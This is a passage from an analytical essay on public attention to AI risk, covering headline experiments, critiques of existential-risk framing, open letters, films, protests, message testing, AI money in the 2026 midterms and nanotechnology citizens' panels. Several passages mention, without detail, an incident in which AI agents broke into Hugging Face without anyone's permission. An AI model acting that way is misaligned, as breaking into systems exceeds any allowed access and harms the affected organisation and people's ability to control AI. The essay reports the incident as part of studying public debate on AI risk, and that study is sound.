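69 × 0.05 ≈ 3.5.

The headlines made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe, by up to 7% of the five-point scale's range, but did not consistently reduce concern about immediate harms. Whatever people had read, they rated AI as more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

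The one fall in the table narrowly missed the usual threshold of 0.05, so it deserves some attention. The third experiment did not reproduce it. That experiment's unadjusted P of 0.45 implies a margin of error of about 0.29 points, so the true effect there could be anything from a fall of 0.18 to a rise of 0.40. A simple average of the two results is a small fall:

(−0.42 + 0.11) ÷ 2 ≈ −0.16, or less than 2% of the scale's width.

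Even a real fall in how much people think AI's present harms matter might not mean they have been distracted from them. Someone who has just read about human extinction may consider a biased hiring program less significant by comparison and still want the government to ban it.

The participants came from an online panel, but random assignment makes the comparisons between groups fair. A bigger limitation is that they read five headlines once, and months of news may have a different effect. They could also raise one rating without lowering another, whereas newspapers and legislatures have limited space and time. A survey experiment can't show how editors, legislators or donors choose what to leave out. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that the results leave open what happens to funding and regulators' attention.

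The AI Now Institute's *Recasting Regulation as a Barrier to Innovation* argues that existential risk crowded out other subjects in policy fights and drew attention away from passing new laws and enforcing existing ones. This is possible, but proving it would require knowing what legislators would otherwise have done. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* questions each causal step in such claims. If companies were using talk of extinction to distract people from present harms, for instance, one would expect them to encourage it, but OpenAI's agreements with departing staff restricted criticism of every kind.

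Some indirect evidence suggests that existential risk hasn't displaced much other newspaper coverage, since only about 3% of the AI articles in Allaham and colleagues' 27-country sample mentioned it. *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* argues that concern about one danger generally adds to concern about others. That is plausible for laws that address several dangers at once, such as a duty to test AI systems and report accidents. It is less plausible for research grants, because a foundation can spend each dollar only once.

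### Who defined the danger?

Cremer and Kemp also object that a small, well-funded group has decided what counts as an existential risk. They trace the standard definition to a set of unusual beliefs: that humanity should use technology to become something better, that a universe with more happy beings is a better one, and that the far future should often outweigh the present. On Bostrom's definition, a billion years of sustainable and fair living without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe, as would extinction in a nuclear war. Cremer and Kemp suspect most people would find this absurd, though they admit there are few surveys on the question.

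The field also depends on a few rich donors. By December 2021 Open Philanthropy, a foundation set up by the billionaires Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, had made grants worth $196 million for potential risks from AI, not all of them existential. Cremer wrote in *Democratising Risk—or how EA deals with critics* that some senior scholars had tried to stop publication of her paper with Kemp because they feared offending such donors. (EA is effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good.) Several funders replied that they welcomed the criticism, and one said that those scholars did not speak for Open Philanthropy.

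Other readers disputed the paper's substance. One complained that it often asserted its claims instead of arguing for them, and ignored the difficulty of giving future generations a vote. Another objected to the suggestion that a future without industry might be acceptable, pointing out that nearly half of all children would die in such a world.

In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* (2026), Henry Farrell and Cosma Shalizi criticise the source of the ideas rather than the money, calling it a scandal that a dream from 1990s science fiction still shapes debate about AI. But an idea can come from a novel, or from a billionaire's favourite philosopher, and still be correct. People can also object to the death of everyone alive today without caring about the far future, and Cremer and Kemp agree that nearly every moral view gives reasons to prevent extinction.

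Their criticism is more persuasive about remedies. They note that Toby Ord's *The Precipice* (2020), an influential book on existential risk, recommended research on making advanced AI safe instead of delaying or stopping its development. People who don't share the hope of a high-technology future might well have chosen differently. If so, that would strengthen the case for wider discussion, because somebody has to propose the options a small group would overlook.

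### A debate that is not about superintelligence

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take AI's effects seriously without organising the debate around superintelligence. Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) compared AI to electricity and the internet, and rejected the view of AI as something like a separate species. When the three announced a new research organisation in November 2026, they called AI transformative and expected its capabilities to keep improving quickly. But they think the slow pace at which people and organisations change will limit how fast AI can transform society.

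They argue that many AI executives, and some of the industry's strongest critics, wrongly assume that a superintelligent system would overcome every practical obstacle. They also criticise people who treat existing institutions as fixed and want technology to fit around them. In medicine, for instance, AI may discover drugs faster, but clinical trials would still take years. They want people to discuss how to make testing faster without making it less safe. They also call for more work on resilience, meaning society's ability to withstand harm when other protections fail.

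This would give the public plenty to discuss that doesn't require an opinion on superintelligence. But some dangers don't depend on slow-moving institutions. A terrorist who uses AI to design a pathogen doesn't need a hospital to adopt the technology first, and the agents that broke into Hugging Face didn't need anyone's permission. Better vaccines and disease monitoring would help against the pathogen, but it is less clear what kind of resilience would protect people from an AI system that nobody could control.

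Kapoor and colleagues take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research and plan to test it regularly. In their first results, expert reviewers unambiguously rejected the papers that leading AI agents had written. If later agents do much better, the case for concentrating on slow institutions will weaken.

### Facts and values

Some of these disputes are about facts that researchers could check. They could compare how AI bills fared in American states with heavy and light news coverage, or count legislative hearings on present harms before and after the 2023 statement on extinction. Researchers would find it harder to tell whether warnings sped up investment, because ChatGPT appeared shortly before the most publicised warnings and may also have attracted investors.

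Other disputes would continue even if everyone agreed on the facts. Two people who both put the chance of extinction at 5% may still disagree about whether to go ahead, perhaps because one has a disease that AI might help to cure and the other has young children. They may also disagree about how much future generations matter, whether a comfortable world without further progress would be a tragedy, or whether people have a right to take part in a decision that experts would make better.

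The argument for leaving AI to regulators involves both facts and values. Researchers can study whether an agency is competent and independent of the companies it oversees, but even an excellent agency would need someone to decide how much risk is acceptable.

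## Campaigns to raise attention to AI risk, and tests of what works

Campaigners seeking more discussion of AI's dangers have used open letters, books, films, online videos, street protests and, in 2026, an American election. A campaign can win attention for a few days, keep an issue in people's minds for months or years, or change what governments and companies do. Organisers usually publish figures only for short-term attention, such as signatures and views. Lasting attention and policy changes are harder to trace to a campaign, because so much else happens in the meantime.

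### Open letters

An open letter gains credibility from the reputations of its signatories. It gives reporters famous names and a date for a news story, and shows researchers who worry in private that their colleagues worry too.

More than 30,000 people, including Elon Musk, signed the Future of Life Institute's letter of March 2023. No leading company paused its work for six months as the letter asked, and Musk announced a new AI company that July. The Center for AI Safety's statement in May was 22 words long and made no specific demand, which probably helped it attract signatures from the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Trippenbach and colleagues consider it the most successful effort of this kind at winning public and media attention, but they found little sign that it made people more interested in regulation.

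Politicians did take notice. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, quoted the statement in a speech to the European Parliament that September. Britain held its summit at Bletchley Park in November, and President Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. The statement wasn't the only reason governments acted, since in April, a month before it came out, Britain had already announced the taskforce that became its AI safety institute. President Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025.

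In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a more demanding statement, calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and the public strongly supports it. More than 100,000 people signed, including Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The range of signatories makes the demand harder to dismiss as partisan. But the heads of the leading companies did not sign, and technology's share in Gallup's polls barely changed over the following months.

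*Pacing the Frontier*, a letter signed in July 2026 by employees of the companies it warned about, asked the American government to back an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. Two months later, the heads of several companies publicly supported a slowdown. The letter may have contributed, but the Hugging Face break-in became public at around the same time, so it is hard to say how much.

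### Books, films and online video

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that nobody knows how to give a superintelligent machine the aims its makers want, that a machine with other aims would probably kill everyone, and that governments should therefore agree to stop anyone from building one. The book became a New York Times bestseller.

Even so, few people read any one book. If 100,000 American adults bought a copy, that would be about one in 2,700. A book like this has to work mainly through interviews, reviews and the legislators or officials who read it. Nobody seems to have published a study of whether reading it changed people's minds or led them to act.

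Films reach more people. *The AI Doc: Or How I Became an Apocaloptimist* opened in American cinemas in March 2026. In it, the director Daniel Roher, who is about to become a father, asks company heads and their critics what sort of world his child will live in. This gives viewers a personal reason to care, which Trippenbach and colleagues think warnings of an AI takeover usually lack. The film had no visible effect on AI's rank among national problems in the months after its release, but it could have strongly affected its audience without changing the results of a national poll detectably.

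The evidence for climate films is better. Trippenbach and colleagues list Al Gore's *An Inconvenient Truth* (2006) among films that successfully mobilised the public, and cite a study by the psychologist Jessica Nolan, who found that people who had just seen the film knew more, worried more and were more willing to reduce their emissions. A month later, this willingness had not necessarily led to action. But in *The Al Gore Effect* (2011), the economist Grant Jacobsen found that purchases of carbon offsets rose by about 50% near cinemas that showed the film in the two months after its release, compared with places further away. Buying an offset takes only a few minutes, though, and viewers of *The AI Doc* have no equally easy action to take.

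Online videos are cheaper to make and easier to count. 80,000 Hours drew millions of views in 2025 with a video about the *AI 2027* scenario. Campaigners often compare such projects by cost per view, which can be misleading. Suppose a 40-minute video costs $100,000 and gets 2 million views, and that the average viewer watches 12 minutes:

$100,000 ÷ 2 million views = 5 cents a view, and 2 million × 12 ÷ $100,000 = 240 minutes watched per dollar.

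If people watch several videos each, the channel has fewer viewers than views. With four views per person, it would be reaching 500,000 people at 20 cents each. An advertisement that people skip after a few seconds could cost less per view but much more per minute watched. Marcus Abramovitch and Austin Chen used minutes watched in *How Cost Effective Are AI Safety YouTubers?* (2025), and adjusted them for the audience and for how accurately and relevantly each channel covered AI safety. These adjustments are sensible but depend on personal judgement, and someone who valued an audience of teenagers more than one of officials could get a different ranking. The measure also doesn't include whether anyone changed their mind.

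ControlAI, a campaign group based in London, pays video makers to discuss superintelligence and gives viewers a tool for writing to their representatives. It also briefs politicians privately. By December 2025, more than 100 British parliamentarians had backed its call for binding rules on the most powerful AI systems. This support is a better measure of success than video views, because politicians who back the call are taking a public position. However, the government had not introduced such rules by then, and the briefings may have mattered more than the videos.

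### Protest

Protesters can get news coverage without famous supporters or much money, and can show that some people care enough to give up their time. PauseAI, founded in the Netherlands in 2023, has organised small demonstrations in several countries. In June 2025 its members protested outside Google DeepMind's London office, accusing the company of breaking a promise about safety reports. Two months later, 60 British politicians signed a letter from PauseAI making the same complaint. In September 2025 a few protesters went on hunger strike outside the offices of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The strikes were covered around the world, but neither company agreed to their demands.

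In *Agenda Seeding* (2020), the political scientist Omar Wasow studied a much larger movement, the civil rights protests of 1960 to 1972. Trippenbach and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that campaigns can change policy. Nonviolent protests moved news coverage and speeches in Congress towards the protesters' concerns, and the Democratic share of the presidential vote rose by 1.6% to 2.5% in nearby counties. When protesters used violence, attention moved to law and order instead. Wasow estimates that violent protests in 1968 shifted white voters towards the Republicans by 1.5% to 7.9%.

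AI protests may be too small by comparison to have similar benefits, but violence could still do damage. Feiner reported in April 2026 that three suspects had allegedly attacked Sam Altman's home in two incidents, and that some people on social media had suggested this was justified. If Wasow's results apply, such attacks would get people talking more about executives' safety than about AI safety.

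Residents who oppose nearby data centres seem to be the most effective protesters against AI so far. According to Data Center Watch, they had blocked or delayed $64 billion worth of projects by April. They can object to a particular building at a planning meeting, while people who fear superintelligence have no obvious place to take their objections.

### The Seismic Foundation's message test

Campaigners have to decide which danger to talk about. The best-known test of this choice is by Trippenbach and colleagues, two of whom work for the Seismic Foundation, an organisation that tries to mobilise the public on AI. On 20 and 21 October 2025 they surveyed 1,063 Americans from online panels and weighted the answers by gender, age, region, education and 2024 vote.

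They wrote 18 messages of similar length, three on each of six themes: children, existential risk, inequality, jobs, mental health and weapons of mass destruction. Respondents answered 15 questions. In each, they saw four randomly chosen messages and picked the most and least compelling. The aim was to find out what would make people act, for instance by signing a petition or contacting a representative.

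This method is called MaxDiff, short for maximum difference scaling. A message's score is the number of times people chose it as best, minus the number of times they chose it as worst, divided by the number of times they saw it. Three invented messages show how this works:

| Message | Times shown | Chosen best | Chosen worst | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 200 | 80 | 30 | (80 − 30) ÷ 200 = +0.25 |
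| B | 200 | 90 | 90 | (90 − 90) ÷ 200 = 0 |
| C | 200 | 10 | 10 | (10 − 10) ÷ 200 = 0 |

MaxDiff has an advantage over asking people to rate each message because it makes them choose between messages. Many people would otherwise call nearly all of them important.

Messages about jobs scored highest, followed by messages about children, which also had the most consistent scores. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did moderately well. People were more likely to choose messages on inequality, mental health and existential risk as the least compelling, and existential risk scored lowest overall.

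Responses to the themes varied by group. People aged 65 and over with adult children responded most strongly to jobs and children, those aged 25 to 34 responded most strongly to inequality, and Trump voters were among the most receptive to the weapons theme. Existential risk was the worst or second-worst theme for most groups, but it came fourth of six among people aged 18 to 24. The study's summary is therefore wrong to call it the lowest-performing theme across all demographics.

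Trippenbach and colleagues' conclusion that existential risk "is not an effective theme for engaging the public" doesn't follow from the scores. Every question produces one best choice and one worst, so the average score has to be about zero, and some message has to come last even if they all work. The test could have produced the same ranking whether all 1,063 people would have signed a petition after reading any of the 18 messages or none of them would have.

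The scores also don't show how strongly people disagree. In the invented example, messages B and C both scored zero, although 45% of people who saw B chose it as best and 45% as worst, while hardly anyone had an opinion about C. A campaign that needs broad approval should avoid B, but one that needs a few thousand committed volunteers may do better with B than with C or even A.

The small number of messages is another weakness. On average, people saw each message about 3,500 times:

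1,063 × 15 × 4 ÷ 18 ≈ 3,543.

This is enough to score each message quite precisely, but each theme still depends on only three messages. One mental health message, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore," did so badly that without it the theme's average would have risen to about zero. Three differently worded messages about extinction might also have done better or worse. Trippenbach and colleagues acknowledge that they could test only a few of the many possible messages.

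The result for weapons of mass destruction also complicates the conclusion. Few respondents can have experienced anything like an AI-designed pathogen, which could kill millions of people, but the theme did better than mental health, which affects many families. So people may not object to hearing about catastrophe, but may find it more convincing when they can picture how it would happen. Low concern does not obviously explain the low score either, because Trippenbach and colleagues report that around 60% of people in various polls were concerned about losing control of AI. In their own survey of five countries, 57% were concerned about jobs.

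### Other tests of extinction messages

The survey measured which messages people preferred, but it didn't test whether those messages would lead them to act, such as by signing a petition. Experiments that show people one kind of message at a time come closer to measuring persuasion. In Hoes and Gilardi's experiments, headlines about existential risk made people rate AI as more capable of causing a catastrophe. Alexia Georgiadis reported a similar effect in *The Effectiveness of AI Existential Risk Communication to the American and Dutch Public* (2023), in which participants answered questions about the causes of human extinction before and after seeing news items about AI. Both results suggest that people don't simply dismiss the subject, but the researchers questioned participants soon after they had read or watched something, when it would still have been fresh in their minds.

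The message test also came before the events of 2026. *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026), by the research firm Engagious, gives some idea of how much those events may have changed. In a dial test, people listen to a script and turn a dial up or down to show how they feel about it. Engagious held two rounds in July and August with conservative men, conservative women, liberal men and liberal women.

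In the first round, the script gave warnings from Musk, Altman and Dario Amodei, who run AI companies, as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. Before the second round, the full story of the Hugging Face break-in came out, and Engagious replaced the executives' warnings with a simple account of what the AI agents had done. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect". Warnings that had sounded like speculation in July now seemed believable, and many participants were horrified.

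Most of them had not heard of the break-in, which helps explain why it changed AI's rank in the polls so little. An incident can't be a focusing event for people who haven't heard of it, but campaigners may still find it useful to tell them about it.

The participants also brought up science fiction, including *The Terminator*, *2001: A Space Odyssey* and episodes of *Star Trek*. Trippenbach and colleagues fear that such stories make the danger look like fantasy. In the second round, though, the script acknowledged the likeness to Hollywood films, and Engagious thinks this gave people a familiar point of reference. Perhaps the films help when people have a real case to compare them with, and otherwise do harm.

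This is weaker evidence than an experiment. Engagious does not report the number of participants or name a client. It also changed other parts of the script between rounds, for instance replacing the claim that AI makes people dumber with the claim that it is dehumanising. No group heard the old script in August, so the other changes or a month of news could explain part of the improvement. Engagious also found the arguments in an opposing script weak, but a script written by the industry itself might have done better.

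In the first round, before anyone heard about the break-in, participants supported six policies whether or not they worried about catastrophe. These included government testing of AI systems, a duty to report incidents, a "kill switch" for emergencies and more say for citizens over data centres. Conservatives preferred specific measures like these to "more regulation" in general. Some liberals doubted that the government would enforce the rules competently.

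Researchers can also miss issues that later prove important. Clearer Thinking asked 403 people about 16 worries in October 2025 but, as it later pointed out, left out the effects of data centres on local communities. The Seismic Foundation's test had no theme for data centres or electricity bills either. A year later, these were among the most common AI subjects in American election advertisements.

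### Familiar harms or extinction?

The message test is part of a dispute among people who all want stronger rules. Trippenbach and colleagues want campaigners to start with jobs, children, mental health and relationships, because people already care about these. Once enough people demand action, politicians have a reason to resist AI companies. Public anger about teenagers' suicides could lead to safety tests before release, independent audits, legal liability and protection for whistleblowers, which would also help against catastrophic risks.

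They compare this with environmental policy, in which people worried separately about dirty air, disappearing species and energy supplies before "the environment" became a single political cause. But they admit that this result is not guaranteed. Politicians might stop at age limits or parental controls. The parental controls that OpenAI introduced after the Raines' lawsuit do not help control a more powerful AI system.

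They also recommend choosing the audience carefully. They surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries, sorted them into 20 groups, and singled out two that were worried and politically active. "Tech-Positive Urbanites" use AI a lot and fear for their own jobs. "World Guardians" are older and better off, worry more about society than about themselves, and already have some interest in existential risk. Sixty percent of World Guardians think there is too little AI regulation. So even on this approach, a message about extinction might suit some audiences.

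In *A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger* (2025), Soares argues that people who believe AI may kill everyone should say so plainly, including to politicians. Soares reports that officials have often responded better to frank warnings than to cautious ones. This is one campaigner's experience, and officials who agree to a meeting may be unusually open to the subject. But the essay makes a good point about how people judge sincerity, since someone who is visibly embarrassed by a belief gives listeners a reason to doubt it.

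Hiding one's real reasons is also risky. If a group campaigns on jobs and voters later discover that its leaders care mainly about extinction, the voters may feel deceived, and opponents will point it out. Trade unions and parents' groups can already speak for workers and children, usually with more authority, but there may be nobody to talk about extinction if the people who fear it don't.

The argument campaigners need depends on the policy they want. Engagious' first round suggests that people can support safety tests and incident reports without believing in catastrophe, so campaigns for those policies may need only familiar harms. Campaigners who want an international ban on superintelligence, however, have to persuade people of the danger that would justify it. Hardly anyone would ask the United States and China for a treaty banning it to protect call-centre jobs, and a government that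 agreed for that reason would drop the treaty as soon as the economy needed help.

Engagious recommends combining the two approaches by starting with jobs, data centres and children, moving on to the Hugging Face break-in and then catastrophe, and finishing with specific rules. Nobody seems to have compared this order with a direct warning in a randomised experiment. Researchers could send each message to thousands of people chosen at random, give them a link to write to their representatives, and count how many use it at the time and six months later.

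### The money in the 2026 midterms

The American elections of November 2026 were a much larger but poorly controlled test. Two rival networks of super PACs tried to influence who would write the rules on AI. Leading the Future wants light regulation and national rules that override state laws. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, is also among its biggest donors. Public First, which is unrelated to the British polling firm of the same name, wants stronger safeguards. A related nonprofit, Public First Action, received $20 million from Anthropic, according to WYSU (2026). Each network has one arm for Democrats and another for Republicans.

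Leading the Future and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million by April (Axios, *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up*, 2026). But by late June, the groups that wanted more safety rules had spent nearly $28 million, compared with $22 million on the other side (Fortune, 2026). AI super PACs eventually spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats (Stan, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*, 2026).

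The biggest fight was over one Democratic primary in New York. Alex Bores, a state legislator, had helped to write New York's law on AI safety. Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, and Public First spent about $15 million in support. Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) summarises an analysis by Sledge that puts the total a little lower, at $21.3 million out of the $50.7 million that the two networks spent in all the primaries:

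21.3 ÷ 50.7 ≈ 42%.

Bores came second, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future defeated Bores, as it wanted, but did not get a candidate who opposed regulation. Bot Mutiny reports that Bores thinks all this money at least brought AI more attention. He had reason to look for something good in his loss, but a primary for one House seat would not have become national news about AI without the spending.

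The networks' advertisements seldom mentioned AI. Particle.news' *AI-Backed PACs Flood 2026 Primaries With Cash While Avoiding AI in Ads* reports that in the early primaries both sides mostly talked about immigration, Donald Trump and health care. They were trying to elect friendly legislators, so it made sense to talk about whatever wins votes. The $79 million is therefore a poor measure of how much voters heard about AI.

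In the general election, Leading the Future spent mostly on safe seats. The most it spent on a competitive race was $4.8 million supporting Darline Graham, the Republican candidate for the Senate in South Carolina. The Democrat, Annie Andrews, called her "Data Center Darline" and won. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, found that the side backed by crypto and AI super PACs lost nine of the first twelve competitive races to be decided. This count is weak evidence of a heavy defeat for the AI industry, because it combines two industries and includes groups on both sides of the argument about AI. AI groups accounted for less than a third of the $250 million.

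Groups that favoured safety rules did better and "won big", according to Hashim (2026) in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*. They probably owed much of this to the Democratic landslide, since any group that backed mostly Democrats would have done well. Public First Action had also promised $15 million to support a dozen Republicans, the Arizona Capitol Times (2026) reported in August, and Stan notes that most Republicans backed by either side lost. Showing that the money helped would require comparing these candidates with similar ones who received none.

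### What voters did

In a New York Times/Siena poll in October, less than 0.5% of voters named AI or data centres as the issue that mattered most to their vote, while 22% named the economy. In *Was this the AI election?*, Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) also cite a Reuters/Ipsos poll in which 3% picked AI as the country's most important problem. They conclude that AI was not the main issue in any campaign but contributed to worries about corruption, jobs and electricity bills. In the Times's poll of battleground states, AI still ranked above crime, guns and racism.

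Exit polls are weaker evidence against this than they first appear. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that data centres were a major factor for more than half of voters, but the pollsters had named the issue, and voters could call several factors major. Most people who opposed a data centre in their community voted for Democrats. Most Republicans also opposed one but still voted for Republicans, which suggests that the issue mattered to them but did not decide their vote.

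The parties' own behaviour is better evidence that AI had become useful in campaigns. Tech Oversight's *The AI Election* (2026) counted 136 federal and state governors' races in which Democrats or their allies ran advertisements about holding technology companies to account. It found only two such advertisements from 2020 to 2024. Tech Oversight, an advocacy group opposed to the power of large technology companies, argues that campaigns test messages carefully before paying to broadcast them. That is true, but consultants also copy each other, and a message that tests well may win few votes. Most of the advertisements were about data centres, the cost of living and rich donors.

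At least one campaign, in Montana, went much further and showed Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction. Other Democrats put $4 million into advertisements in four contested House districts to test the effect of anxiety about AI, according to Curi (2026), in *In the first "AI election," Democrats launch an ad blitz*. Neither was a good test, because Democrats gained seats all over the country, so a win in one of these districts would not show that the advertisements worked. The campaigns would have needed to broadcast them in randomly chosen areas and compare the results with the rest.

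Trapnell (2026), in *Map shows how data center measures fared across 10 states*, counted 41 local ballot measures on data centres, 21 of them in Ohio. Voters went against data centres in all but one. Several Ohio towns, including Granville and Piqua, approved outright bans, and others banned data centres that use more than 25 megawatts. Mahoney (2026), in *Revolting Against Data Centers, Voters in Nearly 40 Towns Reject Projects*, attributes the results to anger over utility costs and pollution.

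This is the best support so far for campaigning on familiar harms. Data centres got people's attention, kept it for months and led to changes in local rules, and hardly anyone had to form a view on superintelligence. The communities that voted mostly did so because residents were already upset, so a national vote would probably have been less one-sided.

It is less clear that these votes make AI safer. A ban in Granville doesn't require anyone to test an AI system, and companies can build their data centres elsewhere. The effect might be larger if restrictions spread. After the election, Goldman Sachs warned that temporary bans could affect about 45% of the data-centre capacity companies planned to add in the United States. Bans on that scale could slow AI development for a while, or move some of it to countries with weaker rules.

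Federal rules on the AI systems themselves depend on the new Congress. Hashim expects it to pass a law in early 2027 that requires testing and approval of the most powerful models, partly because legislators have less reason to fear Leading the Future. However, Revell (2026) points out in *How Democrats’ midterm gains could reshape the political landscape for AI* that President Trump can veto it. On the morning after the election, Hashim thought the Democrats might have as many as 56 senators and 261 representatives. Overriding a veto takes 67 senators and 290 representatives if everyone votes, so even then the Democrats would need 11 Republican senators and 29 Republican representatives to join them.

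## Citizens' panels and other organised public discussion

A citizens' panel is a small group of people, often chosen by lot, who hear evidence on an issue, deliberate and make recommendations. British and American researchers ran several panels on nanotechnology in the 2000s, and universities, charities and companies now run them on AI.

### Why Britain and America tried it on nanotechnology

Upstream engagement means consulting the public on a technology before its uses and rules are settled. In Britain the idea grew out of two disputes in the 1990s. In the first, ministers insisted that British beef was safe, and then scientists linked mad cow disease to a fatal brain disease in people. Imports of genetically modified (GM) soya set off the second in 1996, and the government consulted the public on GM crops too late. *Democratic technologies* (Gavelin, Wilson and Doubleday, 2007), a review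 of six British nanotechnology projects, reports that officials concluded people should have a say while their views can still affect what scientists develop.

The projects also broke with the older theory that people distrust science because they know too little about it, which critics such as the sociologist Brian Wynne called the "deficit model". The physicist Richard Jones sets out the critics' argument in *Public Engagement and Nanotechnology*, an article on his blog, Soft Machines. They argue that people may doubt the companies and officials in charge of a technology, and that science lessons won't remove that doubt.

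Nanotechnology looked like a good test of early public dialogue. When the Royal Society and the Royal Academy of Engineering called for such dialogue in 2004, the technology's direction was still open and most people had no fixed opinion of it. Guston (2008) notes that a 2003 US law on nanotechnology research already called for public input, and that US scientists and officials also feared another GM backlash. Governments had mixed motives, though. The British government wanted to hear people's concerns, but it also called public dialogue crucial to "securing a future for nanotechnologies", which seems to assume that they should have one.

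### NanoJury UK, 2005

NanoJury UK met in Halifax, in the north of England, in June and July 2005. Its backers were a Cambridge University nanoscience centre, Greenpeace, The Guardian and a research centre at Newcastle University, which ran the sessions. To reach people whom scientists and officials rarely hear from, they recruited 16 residents through letters to people on the electoral register and through youth and community workers. The jury cost £45,000 and took a good deal of unpaid staff time.

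The jurors first spent eight evenings on young people, exclusion and crime in their area, a subject they had chosen themselves. They then spent 25 hours on nanotechnology, in ten sessions. An oversight panel representing different interests picked six witnesses from universities, industry and campaign groups. One of them, Jim Thomas of the ETC Group, argued for a moratorium.

NanoJury UK's *Our provisional recommendations* lists 20 proposals and the jurors' support for each. Six had clear support, four had support but left some jurors unsure, and the other ten had only minority support. The popular proposals included more openness about public spending on nanotechnology, investment in research that would bring jobs to Britain, and safety tests and plain-English labels for manufactured nanoparticles. The jurors also wanted scientists to communicate better, and some had felt patronised.

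One unpopular proposal was to make phones cut out when people overuse them, so that the poor would not fall into debt. The jurors explained that they had heard from a witness who worked with poor communities in Uganda. A single witness could evidently put an unusual idea on the list, so the people who pick the witnesses have a good deal of influence, as do those who run the meetings. Jones, who took part in the exercise, admired the facilitators but wrote in Soft Machines' *Nanojury UK* that they had "immense power", and that the lead facilitator admitted he did not always keep his own politics out of it.

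The evidence on whether the jurors changed their minds is thin. Four of them presented the results in London that September. According to NanoJury UK (2005), they said learning more had not made them more negative. They told a reporter they were very positive about nanotechnology, provided somebody could assure its safety. But these four were the ones who could find time to travel, and they may have been keener than the other 12. The jury as a whole did not ask for a moratorium, although it had heard the case for one.

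Adrian Butt, who chaired the government's coordinating group on nanotechnology, promised to discuss the recommendations and report back, but cautioned that such exercises provide "social intelligence" and do not determine policy by themselves. When Gavelin and colleagues published their review in 2007, the jurors were still waiting for the response. One likely reason, which people at the London event had already noticed, was that no part of government considered it its job to deal with the jury's broad questions, such as what public research money is for.

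Doug Parr of Greenpeace, who started the project, conceded that the recommendations might look like "a mixture of the obvious and the implausible". But he also pointed out in *NanoJury UK* that neither the jurors nor the experts on the oversight panel could give an overview of what Britain was spending on nanotechnology and why. The 16 jurors from Halifax revealed this gap in 25 hours, and it was useful for the government to know about.

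### The National Citizens' Technology Forum, 2008

The American exercise was larger. In March 2008 researchers at Arizona State University and North Carolina State University asked people in six places, from New Hampshire to California, to discuss the use of nanotechnology and related fields to enhance human abilities, for instance with brain implants. *National Citizens’ Technology Forum* (Hamlett, Cobb and Guston, 2008) reports that 74 people took part. They had answered newspaper and internet advertisements, and each received $500 at the end. The organisers tried to make the panels resemble the US population, with uneven success. Thirty-one percent of the panellists had been to graduate school, compared with 9% of Americans, and 9% were Republicans, compared with 27% of Americans.

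The panellists first read a briefing of about 60 pages, which two outside reviewers had checked for accuracy and balance. Each group met for a weekend. All six groups then joined nine two-hour online sessions, where they could question five specialists in subjects such as law, philosophy and nanotechnology. After a second weekend, each group wrote its own report.

All six groups were concerned about whether regulation would work, and all wanted the public to have more information, including through more panels like theirs. Five wanted research on treating disease to come before research on enhancement. Three worried about terrorists or unexpected military uses.

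The organisers also gave the panellists a questionnaire before and after. One question asked how the risks and benefits compared.

| Opinion | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits exceed risks | 23% | 46% |
| Risks equal benefits | 16% | 23% |
| Risks exceed benefits | 6% | 28% |
| No opinion | 55% | 3% |

Support for the technology doubled, but mainly because so many people had formed an opinion. Among those who had one, the share seeing more benefit than risk hardly changed:

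23 ÷ 45 ≈ 51% before, and 46 ÷ 97 ≈ 47% after.

The share seeing more risk than benefit more than doubled:

6 ÷ 45 ≈ 13% before, and 28 ÷ 97 ≈ 29% after.

On another question, the share who were at least somewhat certain that benefits would exceed risks fell from 82% to 66%. The 82% is hard to reconcile with the 55% who had no opinion, so the "before" answers were probably not very reliable. The share who were worried rose from 65% to 80%, while 98% called themselves hopeful both times.

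The panellists did learn a good deal. Their average score on six factual questions rose from 4 to 5.3. Hamlett and colleagues had no comparison group, but the panellists would hardly have learned that much about nanotechnology in a month without taking part.

The forum's recruiters had said its purpose was to produce recommendations for policymakers. But *The U.S. National Citizens' Technology Forum on Human Enhancement*, a later study, found no formal or direct link between the results and any policymaker's decisions. The panellists may have sensed this, since by the end they felt more competent to discuss such issues but less able to affect politics.

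### What came of two decades of engagement

The best evidence that public discussion influences decisions comes from a British exercise. In 2008 the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council had to choose which medical uses of nanotechnology to fund. It commissioned two workshops in each of four cities, where 88 members of the public, 22 per city, discussed six possible uses. Participants liked targeted drugs with fewer side effects, and early diagnosis, because it would let people change how they live. They were uneasy about devices that would both diagnose a condition and release the treatment, since these might take control away from patients.

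The council's expert advisers then recommended the two uses that the public had favoured. Jones wrote on Soft Machines that the workshops significantly influenced the decision. Jones advised the research councils, and so was well placed to know but not neutral. The advisers had also consulted scientists, doctors and companies, and might have made the same choice without the workshops. But a committee of experts could easily have missed the point about control.

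Gavelin and colleagues found that by 2007 only one institution, the Environment Agency, had formally responded to any of the earlier projects. It replied to 13 east London residents who had considered using nanoparticles to clean polluted land. But the residents had mostly wanted to talk about something else, and only one of their 12 recommendations was specifically about cleaning land.

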